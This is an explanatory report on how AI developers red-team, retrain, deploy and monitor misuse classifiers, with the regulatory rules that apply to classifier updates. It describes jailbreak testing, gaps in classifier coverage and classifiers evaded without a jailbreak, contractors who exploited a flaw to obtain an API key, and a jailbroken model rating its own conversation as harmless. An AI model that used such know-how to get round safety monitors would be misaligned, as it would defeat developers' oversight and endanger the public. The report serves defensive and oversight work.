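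The developer would conclude that nothing had changed if it relied only on Team A, and that the new version was four times as hard to break if it relied only on Team B. The right answer is the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1 × 4) = 2, meaning that the new version is twice as hard to break.

This design requires a working copy of the old version, and it assumes that experience with the first version tested helps equally with the second, whichever order the team tests them in. If an attack that beats the new version also works on the old one, Team B's second test might take minutes, and the combined result would exaggerate the improvement. A simpler check is to include some new testers in each round and compare their results with those of the testers who were new when they tested the earlier version.

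As testers gain experience, later versions look weaker than they are, which at least errs on the side of caution. Training a new version on the testers' own attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because testers have favorite methods and the new version may stop those without being much harder for anyone else to attack. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues therefore trains on its red team's attacks only through the same patching process that it applies to attacks by real users.

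Returning testers may also know the answers to the test questions, which helps them see what a response is missing and when to stop. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling all testers the answers in advance but forbidding them from just getting the model to repeat those answers. This makes the test easier than a real attack, so it understates the effort a novice would need, but it reduces the advantage returning testers have over new ones.

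Comparing average times to success can also mislead. Anthropic's mean of 50 hours covers only the four people who finished its chemical weapons challenge. If 40 people finished on a later version, the mean could still be 50 hours even though the safeguards were clearly weaker. The developer should instead report what share of all testers, including those who gave up, had succeeded after 10 hours, 20 hours and so on.

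### Government testers and successive versions

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested successive safeguard versions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have published the fullest accounts of this testing. Statements by NIST (the US standards agency) and UK AISI (*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*) are short and refer readers to the companies' posts.

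OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle of testing that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes in policy enforcement and further classifier training. OpenAI also tested its improved monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

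Some of the vulnerabilities were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed them, so at least part of any repeat test should use the complete product.

Toward the end of testing, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags, which OpenAI expects would eventually get a real attacker banned. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is fairly convincing, because the testers had months of practice and help that real attackers lack. They could read the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. But OpenAI had also been strengthening the system against these same testers, and it doesn't report how many hours each version took to break. Its separate campaigns,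 with more than 5,000 hours of testing, might show whether other attackers also found the later versions harder to break, but the post gives only the total hours.

CAISI's work with OpenAI focused more on the security of ChatGPT Agent than on misuse. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack took over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day but doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack afterward.

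Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes evaluated several versions of its classifiers, before and after deployment. Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on a less protected model and then refine it. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

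A restructured system needs new adversarial testing more than a patched one does, because less of it resembles what testers attacked before. Anthropic reports that sustained collaboration helped outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities. If testers find more vulnerabilities in a new version, then, the reason could be that the testers improved rather than that the classifiers got worse. Neither company has published results for each version, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

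UK AISI had recommended repeated testing before these accounts appeared. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards, including any "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either producing it or assessing it.
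4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are together sufficient.

The last step matters most for classifier updates. Good launch results aren't enough if the developer has no adequate plan for later testing. Safeguards that were strong enough at launch may not stay that way, and UK AISI gives new jailbreaks as an example of why. Retraining the classifier could also weaken them. If the developer retrains weekly, a yearly reassessment would skip about 50 versions.

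This kind of government testing depends on companies' cooperation. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos runs with fewer safeguards than the public models, so this doesn't show that the public classifiers went untested. But testers who get a system after launch can't influence the safeguards it launches with.

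### Retraining within hours or days

In rapid response, a developer watches for new jailbreaks and quickly retrains the classifier to stop them. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this in *Rapid Response* (2024) because attackers had publicly broken even leading defenses within hours of their release.

The researchers tested the method with six known jailbreaking strategies on three language models, with Llama Guard 2 screening each model's prompts. For each strategy, they had another language model turn one successful attack into many variations that pursued different harmful goals. They then fine-tuned the guard model on these variations and on harmless prompts. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new uses of the same strategies and more than 15 on altered forms of them. The average success rate after fine-tuning was about 1.3% with the full set of variations, compared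 with 12% without them.

Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate the same, so the gain didn't come from simply blocking more. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. They caution that the guard had probably never seen conversations from WildChat, the collection they used to measure refusals, and may have partly learned to recognize that collection.

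The altered attacks were meant to simulate attackers adapting, but the researchers chose them beforehand, and nobody used what the retrained guard blocked to devise new ones. The results are therefore strong evidence that retraining on one example can teach a guard to block a whole family of known attacks, but weak evidence of how long attackers would take to find a new attack that works.

Anthropic tested the same method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, divided by date. Training the classifier on variations of attacks from the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The split by date makes the test more realistic because the later attacks include what people had learned in the meantime, though they had learned it by attacking the old classifier. Training also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions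 from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Newer systems, such as Sangfor's guardrail, are routinely retrained, though Sangfor decides whether to deploy a new version by testing it on stored prompts. UK AISI attributes improvements in some companies' safeguards partly to the rapid repair of universal jailbreaks.

A developer can also test the patching process itself. When a tester finds a jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations and giving each to a different tester, who tries to get as many answers as possible before the developer's patches stop that variation. This gives a better estimate of how much harm one jailbreak allows than a single lucky discovery would. The result remains useful after the next retraining as long as the patching process stays the same.

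### Patch first or test first

If a developer waits for a full adversarial test before deploying a patch, a known vulnerability stays open longer. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. If such a jailbreak appears every 20 days on average and a patch takes two days, one is available about 10% of the time. If every patch had to wait another five days for an expert test, the figure would rise to 35%, above Anthropic's estimate.

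The alternative is to immediately release a patch that tightens the classifier and test it afterward. The argument for this is that attackers can already use a public jailbreak, but won't at first know about any hole the patch opens. This argument is much weaker if only a bounty participant and the developer know about the jailbreak, because a few days of testing then add little risk. Anthropic's response time depends partly on whether a jailbreak is widely known and how much of the model's ability it preserves. In 2026, Anthropic drafted a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could help decide which ones justify releasing a patch before testing it.

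Retraining can make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch, which is the bigger problem with patching first. The developer can prevent this by keeping the old classifier running and blocking whatever either version flags. The developer can then release the patch quickly after checking only for false positives, and testers can evaluate the new classifier before it replaces the old one.

False positives limit this approach because they can build up with each patch that tightens the classifier. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may design attacks around it. If patches are frequent, testing postponed until after an update can remain unfinished indefinitely, because the developer replaces each version before experts finish testing it. The developer could avoid this by setting a deadline for testing and returning to the combined system if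 the deadline is missed.

Developers may be able to repeat adversarial testing without delaying an update. At Anthropic, deploying a retrained classifier could take days, and an automated attacker could be run against both the old and new versions during that time.

When a single answer could do serious damage, it is safer to restrict access to the affected capability until a tested fix is ready. Peng and colleagues point out that a developer can't rely on rapid response alone in these cases, because the harm may happen before anyone notices the jailbreak. Leaving the capability available while testing a patch is even riskier, because the jailbreak stays usable for longer. Restricting access can burden legitimate users, so the developer should decide in advance which categories of harm justify it.

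When an update loosens the classifiers, the developer can finish the adversarial tests before release, because the delay doesn't leave a known vulnerability open. It does mean that some legitimate users have their requests blocked for longer.

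## Checking the classifier in the running system

Even a thoroughly tested new classifier may not be running everywhere its assessors assumed, which can leave some users' traffic unscreened. After release, the developer has to check that the assessed version scores all the traffic it should and still catches harmful requests in the running system. If a company uses another provider's classifier, the provider may also change it without telling the company.

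### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own systems. It uses contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic began deploying models with blocking biology classifiers in May 2025, but those classifiers did not screen any traffic on these human feedback platforms until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

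Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the individuals and small groups in Anthropic's basic threat model for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at a vendor.

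The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms." Nobody could find the harmful exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

This failure was in the classifiers' coverage and did not involve retraining. The classifiers could have kept the weights, threshold and policy that Anthropic had assessed, in which case every regression test and red-team exercise would have given the same results as before. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025, the month the gap opened, had warned that the effectiveness of its safeguards might shift as attackers and defenders adapted, but attackers on the contractor platforms would not have needed to adapt.

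The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the gap was still open. It rated the models' contribution to this category of risk "very low but not negligible." It also described two checks that might have been expected to find the problem. Anthropic periodically listed its deployed models across its products and platforms, and it regularly sent identical test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to see whether all three blocked the same content. But Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface."

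The February report considered what would happen if the output classifiers went down and the models kept answering. Anthropic said it would treat this as somewhat like, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and expected such events to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the models answered without output classifiers running for eleven months, though only for people with access to those platforms.

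### What the review could show

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | No count given |
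| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

For ordinary contractors, this is fairly reassuring, provided that Sonnet 5 caught most of the harmful transcripts. The evidence about red-teamers is weaker. Anthropic thought a threat actor could have used a red-teaming job as their route, and the job would have given them an excuse to ask about weapons. If one person had produced five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts for real use, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. A better test would be to check the accounts behind those transcripts and whether each prompt matched an assigned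 task.

Anthropic has since revised its judgment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low in the August report, but for different reasons. It wrote that the gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." That seems right, because the discovery is evidence about how well the company's checks find such gaps, even if a review shows that this one did little harm.

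In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which was available this way for about two weeks with no biology classifiers blocking content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

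In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the contractor gap that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had literally gone around them, without needing a jailbreak. A developer that receives such a report should therefore first check whether the classifier scored the exchange, because retraining it on the reported prompt would not help if it never ran.

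Mowshowitz also quotes the August report on a similar failure elsewhere in the company. Filters meant to remove certain transcripts from training data had been misconfigured for several model generations, and no one had noticed. Although these filters were not safety classifiers, they too went a long time without working properly in production.

### Recording which version ran

The most direct way to check coverage is to log, for every exchange, which classifier version scored it, which threshold applied and whether the user had an exemption. The logged version should come from the running classifier, because a deployment setting shows only which version the developer intended to run.

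The server that runs the main model should keep a separate count of exchanges. If the only records come from the classifier, a classifier that never runs leaves no trace. The developer can then compare the two counts:

coverage = exchanges scored by the assessed version / exchanges the model answered or blocked

Suppose the model handles 10 million exchanges in a day. The new classifier scores 9.7 million of them, so its coverage is 97%. The old version scores 200,000 on servers that have not yet updated, and no classifier scores the remaining 100,000. If approved exemptions account for 60,000 of the unscored exchanges, the other 40,000 are unexplained. They make up only 0.4% of the total, but they could be all the traffic from one product. The developer therefore needs this figure for each product, platform and type of account.

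Counting flags for each product would also have exposed the contractor gap. At the 0.05% flag rate from the Sonnet 4.5 shadow deployment, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors' conversations differ from customers', so working classifiers might have produced far more or fewer. But zero flags in eleven months should have prompted someone to ask whether the classifiers were on.

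The developer also has to decide what the system does when the classifier's verdict is missing. If the system returns an error, users will complain and engineers will quickly find the fault, which can go unnoticed if the system answers anyway and appears to work normally. For the most dangerous categories, an error is the safer default, even though a classifier outage then makes the product unavailable to legitimate users too.

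### Planted test requests

Logs can be wrong, so developers also send test requests through the live system and check the responses. Anthropic, for example, sent identical prompts to three platforms.

A useful set includes clearly harmful requests, which any working version should block, and benign requests, which reveal a classifier that blocks everything. After an update, the developer should add requests that the old and new versions treat differently, because only these can reveal a server still running the old version. Requests that score just above the threshold are also useful, since their verdicts will change if someone raises the threshold by mistake.

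One request per product isn't enough to reliably detect a fault that affects only some servers. Suppose 2% of servers are running without the classifier and each test request reaches a server at random. The chance that n requests all miss the fault is 0.98^n, so it takes 149 requests to bring that chance below 5%. A developer can easily automate that many tests, but must repeat them for every product and platform.

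Test requests also have to take the same path as real ones. An ordinary API account would not have revealed Anthropic's gap, because its requests would not have carried the internal-use flag. A test would have needed to use a contractor's account on a contractor's platform. An account that sends harmful prompts every day may get banned, and if the developer protects it from bans, that protection must not change how the classifiers treat its traffic.

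Bug bounties can show how hard the classifiers are to beat, but not which customers' traffic the classifiers screen. In Anthropic's program, participants attack a free version of the model set up for the bounty, where the company can monitor and train on their attempts.

### Auditing exemptions

Some traffic is supposed to go unscreened. In February, Anthropic reported that a large life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and that a few hundred other users were exempt. It also allowed any number of appropriately authorized users of Claude Gov, its product for classified US government networks, to work without the classifiers. Anthropic manually vets commercial exemptions, and since November 2025 it has granted them to individuals at large organizations rather than to whole organizations.

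These controls are sensible, but they cover only the exemptions Anthropic knew about. The contractor gap involved nearly five times as many people as all the commercial exemptions on that list combined, and an audit that only checked the listed approvals would have missed them. The developer should instead start from the traffic, find every exchange without a classifier verdict, and trace it to a named approval with a reason and an expiry date.

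An attacker can also gain access through an approved exemption. Anthropic treats a key stolen from an exempt customer as one way an attacker could get help, and pays threat intelligence firms to look for leaked keys. The developer can also watch for changes in how a customer uses an exemption. If a company has an exemption for vaccine research and its account starts sending unrelated requests, someone should find out who is using the account.

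### Why flag rates can look normal

Complete coverage doesn't mean that the classifier still works. The figure easiest to monitor is the flag rate, but it combines correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the share of traffic that is harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 90 of the 189 flags were correct. If an update cut the correct flags to 50 and raised the false alarms from 99 to 139, the classifier would still flag 189 requests.

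When harmful requests are very rare, the total number of flags can hide a loss of recall even if false alarms don't rise. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily requests are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall flags 5,000 requests in total. If it stopped catching harmful requests altogether, the count would fall to 4,910. Random variation alone would often change the count by 70 or more from one day to the next, so a drop of 90 would not stand out.

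If a developer keeps resetting the threshold so that the classifier flags a fixed share of benign traffic, a steady flag rate shows only that the resetting works.

Average confidence is no better as a check. In the same example, changes in the scores of all 100 harmful requests could move the average over all traffic by at most 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier can also be confident and wrong, as the frozen toxicity classifier was after its embeddings shifted.

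Cascades like the one Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes hide misses in another way. If an update makes the first stage miss a type of attack, the second stage never scores those attacks, and its error figures may even improve because the difficult cases no longer reach it.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

To find misses, someone has to examine traffic the classifier let through. Reading it at random takes far too long. If 10 of a million unflagged exchanges are harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one.

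Developers can improve the odds by using a slower, stronger classifier to choose what people read. Suppose it marks 2,000 of the million unflagged exchanges as suspicious. Reviewers read 200 of these and find 10 harmful ones, so there are probably about 100 in the whole suspicious group. They also read 1,000 of the other 998,000 and find none. If the live classifier correctly flagged 400 harmful exchanges in the same period, its recall appears to be

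400 / (400 + 100) = 80%

That estimate assumes the stronger classifier missed nothing. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 1,000 exchanges is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 more harmful exchanges in the group the stronger classifier cleared. Recall could then be as low as 11%. To lower the upper limit on missed harmful exchanges to 30, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 exchanges from that group and find no harm. The 80% figure is still useful for comparing months, but a safety case should describe it as an estimate of recall on attacks the stronger classifier can recognize.

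Extra filters can reduce reviewers' work but increase misses. Anthropic also monitors its own staff's AI agents, and Mowshowitz reports that a second stage in that system cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. In two of the test cases, it also discarded most of the true positives. He suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Random review works for misuse too. A small sample won't measure a low miss rate precisely, but it may reveal a large problem that all the classifiers share.

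Sampling also requires stored conversations. Anthropic could investigate the contractor gap because it still had the raw transcripts. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for customers who don't let Anthropic retain their data. The system, which entered public beta in November, looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This extends monitoring to traffic that Anthropic couldn't otherwise examine afterward, but a later search for misses would probably depend on what the customer had kept and was willing to check.

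### Asking the model to assess itself

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to examine past conversations, a practice called offline monitoring, to find jailbreaks that users had discovered. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Since June, it has used a cheaper method that serves much of the same purpose.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after Claude responds, adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the system keeps the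 intermediate results in memory.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it would equal recall only if that classifier were always right. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag about 780 of those and roughly 10,000 others, so reviewers would have to rely on the priority score to decide what to read.

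The strongest evidence for the method comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and that Anthropic used the results to improve its other classifiers. These findings don't show how much misuse the other methods missed in total.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model's report about an answer it has just agreed to give. A jailbreak that got the model to cooperate may also lead it to rate the conversation as harmless. A small separate classifier can interpret less of the context, but the attacker's prompt has not already compromised it. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override.

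The objection is sound, but a model that answers a harmful question may still recognize it as harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a benchmark study of older models, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Self-assessment can catch these failures, but it is much less useful against attacks that hide a request's purpose from the model, so the number of misses it finds is a minimum.

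Self-assessment is particularly useful for judging a classifier update because the main model can stay the same while the classifier changes. Suppose reviewers confirm 12 misses in a million conversations before an update and 30 in a million after it. Chance is unlikely to explain that increase, but a new wave of attacks could. To check, the developer can rerun the old classifier on the 30 missed conversations. The update probably caused much of the increase if the old classifier catches 20 of them, but if it catches none, the attacks have probably changed. When the main model changes too, so does the self-assessment, and the developer has to check it again against a fixed set of labeled conversations.

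### Classifiers run by someone else

Many companies use a moderation endpoint run by another provider, so they can't see the classifier's weights or control when the provider changes them. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that custom policies based on category scores may need recalibration over time.

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a moderation model built on GPT-4o, added two categories for advice on illicit acts, and calibrated the scores to match the probability of a violation more closely. It expected the new scores to be more consistent across future versions, which should make later upgrades easier, but customers moving from the previous model still had to choose their cut-offs again. OpenAI offered the new model under both a dated name and a "latest" name, and a customer who wants stable results should use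 the dated one while it remains available.

Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions from changing scores. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how toxic a comment is likely to seem. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a recent version of the service to rescore the outputs of all the models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models. The ranking of the models by toxicity changed, although their outputs were the same. Researchers who compared older, copied scores with new ones might therefore have credited a model with an improvement that came from the scoring service. Google is closing the service at the end of 2026, so anyone still using it has to move to a different classifier and set new thresholds.

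A saved version of a cloud content filter may lock only part of its configuration. For example, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails lets customers save a numbered snapshot of a guardrail, including which filters are on and how strict they are. The snapshot protects against a colleague changing those settings, but the detection models behind them may still change unless Amazon's terms rule that out.

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight guard model has much more control. After it downloads a version of Llama Guard, the weights stay the same until the company replaces them, and it can store a hash to prove which file it used. It can test the next version for as long as it likes and skip it if recall falls in an important category, as it did for European privacy prompts in the later Llama Guard releases. But the company also has to maintain the servers and respond to new attacks itself.

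Neither arrangement guarantees good detection. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, specialized products sometimes detected almost none of the harmful questions, even when the researchers asked the questions directly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better. A company without the resources to build its own second classifier could use such a model to check a sample of the messages its main filter lets through.

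### A cut-off of 0.80 after a silent upgrade

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a discussion forum and blocks any message that a moderation endpoint scores above 0.80 for harassment. The provider then recalibrates the model because its scores were too high. The new version ranks all messages in the same order but divides the odds implied by each score by three.

A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. After the upgrade, the same message has odds of 4 to 3, or a score of about 0.57. To score 0.80 now, a message must have had odds of 12 to 1 before the upgrade, or a score of about 0.92. The company's cut-off is still 0.80, so it now blocks only messages that used to score above about 0.92.

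Suppose the forum receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 150 are harassment:

| Old score | Harassment | Benign | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.92 | 90 | 30 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.80 to 0.92 | 40 | 60 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Below 0.80 | 20 | 9,760 | Allowed | Allowed |

Recall falls from 87% to 60%, but the filter blocks 30 benign messages a day instead of 90, and the share of blocked messages that are harassment rises from 59% to 75%. Fewer users complain about unfair blocks, and moderators who review only blocked messages conclude that the filter has improved.

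The company could detect the change by sending the same few hundred stored messages to the endpoint every day and comparing the scores. Since the ranking hasn't changed, lowering the cut-off to 0.57 would restore the old decisions. A real upgrade would probably also change the ranking, and then no single cut-off could restore them. The company would have to choose a new cut-off using labeled messages from its own forum, checking recall and false positives separately. Until then, it would only have test results for the old filter.

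## When an update requires a new assessment

Laws, codes of practice and company policies set out when a new AI model needs a safety assessment, but few mention new classifiers. A developer that changes only its classifiers therefore has to work out whether any of these rules apply and, if none do, how much testing the update needs.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Providers can use the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show they meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying duties from August 2, 2026.

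Three US states have passed laws regulating frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but as of December 2026 only California's is in effect. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, whose main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Some of the Illinois duties, including annual audits, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois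 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The companies also have their own frameworks. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report. It lists only what the documents explicitly require or promise.

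| Document | Changed model | Changed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before release of a new model, or of a deliberate change that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | Review of the company's framework if safeguards become materially less effective |
| California SB 53 | Public report, with risk assessments, by the release of a new or "substantially modified" model | No trigger |
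| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No trigger, but a state office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No trigger, but auditors check compliance from 2028 |
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports, plus a discussion of any significantly more capable model | No separate trigger; regular risk reports cover safeguards |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report | Review before release of a novel model, product or form of access | Investigation and action within 30 days of learning of a change that could weaken the safety argument |
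| OpenAI's framework | Assessment of new frontier models and of updates with unexpectedly large capability gains | Assessment if changed deployment conditions make the safeguards report inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Assessment at first release, and of later versions with meaningful new capabilities | Revision of the safety case after release, as needed |

### The EU Code and weakened safeguards

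Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider writes a model report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives five examples, including new capabilities, new uses and serious incidents or near misses. Weaker safeguards are not among them, although the list is illustrative.

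Under Measure 1.3, weaker safeguards are a reason for a company to review its whole framework. The review covers whether the company's processes are adequate and whether staff have followed them, so a company could complete it without retesting a classifier.

The Code also explicitly requires providers to keep their safety mitigations, which can include filters on inputs and outputs, robust enough against attack throughout the model's life, including after every update. An update that leaves the safeguards too weak violates this requirement, whether or not the provider had to test it first.

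A regulator could go further by relying on the Code's definition of a model, under which versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations" are versions of the same model. On that reading, replacing a classifier creates a new version and is a deliberate change to the model. If the change also undermined the justification, the provider would have to finish a full assessment before release.

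Measure 7.6 can also be read as not covering updates to a separate classifier. Under one of the Code's recitals, the chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, and a separate classifier is arguably part of the system. But under the same recital, providers are to consider system architecture because it can affect how well safeguards work. The broader reading, which covers such updates, seems better for an update that greatly loosens a classifier. A routine patch that leaves the justification intact wouldn't trigger Measure 7.6 on either reading.

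Providers of the most capable models must also send an updated report at least every six months to the European AI Office, which oversees these duties. Providers can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Affordances are usually things like access to tools, so a provider that rebuilt its classifiers but did not change the model might claim the exemption. The AI Office could object that the Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources."

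Providers can largely decide for themselves which updates require a new assessment. They have to state in the model report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, and update the report if one of them occurs. If the justification depends on a classifier, these conditions should include a specific classifier failure, such as recall below 95% on a named test.

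Without such a condition, the wording gives providers an incentive not to test their classifier updates. The duty to update depends on what the provider has grounds to believe, and a provider that never runs these tests may never have such grounds. The Code requires continuous risk assessment and monitoring after release, which limits this problem, but it lets the provider decide how often and how thoroughly to test a classifier.

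### State laws that rely on company frameworks

All three state laws require a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." None defines "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model qualifies.

A typical safety classifier is probably not a frontier model, because it needs far less computing power to train and its output is a score or label. The New York and Illinois definitions also refer to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications," which suggests they are about changes to the main model's weights. A regulator could still argue that removing a safeguard substantially modifies the version that people can use. That argument would be stronger if a developer switched off its classifiers for a whole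 category of harm than if it retrained one on new attacks.

The developer's own framework may matter more than this definition. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise to retest safeguards after a material change becomes a legal duty. The New York State Senate's act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with a framework and up to $3 million for each later one. But a vague framework carries less legal risk than a specific one, which gives companies a reason not to promise particular tests.

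The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could apply to outdated test results. If a company reports that its classifiers block 98% of attacks, then raises the threshold and keeps repeating the figure to customers, it would struggle to defend the repeated claim as reasonable. It is less clear whether the company could leave the original report online, but a dated label like Anthropic's "point-in-time snapshot" should help.

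A faulty update may not count as a reportable incident. In New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident involves either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under those definitions, a developer would not have to report that a classifier had stopped working for a month if nobody was harmed. In the EU, the same failure might count as a near miss, which would be a reason to update the model report.

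New York could add requirements without a new law. The office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the act has the power to consider further reporting rules, which could include notice of major safeguard changes. In Illinois, auditors will check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, and will assess its internal controls. They could ask how the developer decided which classifier updates to test, but the Illinois act does not require them to test the classifiers themselves.

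According to Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 federal executive order set up a voluntary government review, again for new frontier models.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's ASL-3 report contains the company's most specific promises about changing safeguards. Anthropic planned to watch for gaps in classifier coverage, differences between products, and new public jailbreaks, among other changes. If it learned of a meaningful change that could weaken the report's argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer would also consider the same factors before Anthropic released a novel model, put an existing one on a new kind of product, or offered a significantly new form of access, such as fine-tuning.

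A new model therefore gets its review before release, while a weakened classifier may stay in use during the investigation. A developer that retrains weekly could release four more versions in those 30 days. That period also starts only when Anthropic learns of the change, which took eleven months for the contractor platforms. The report doesn't list routine retraining as a trigger, although Anthropic arguably knows about a deliberate update from the day it makes it.

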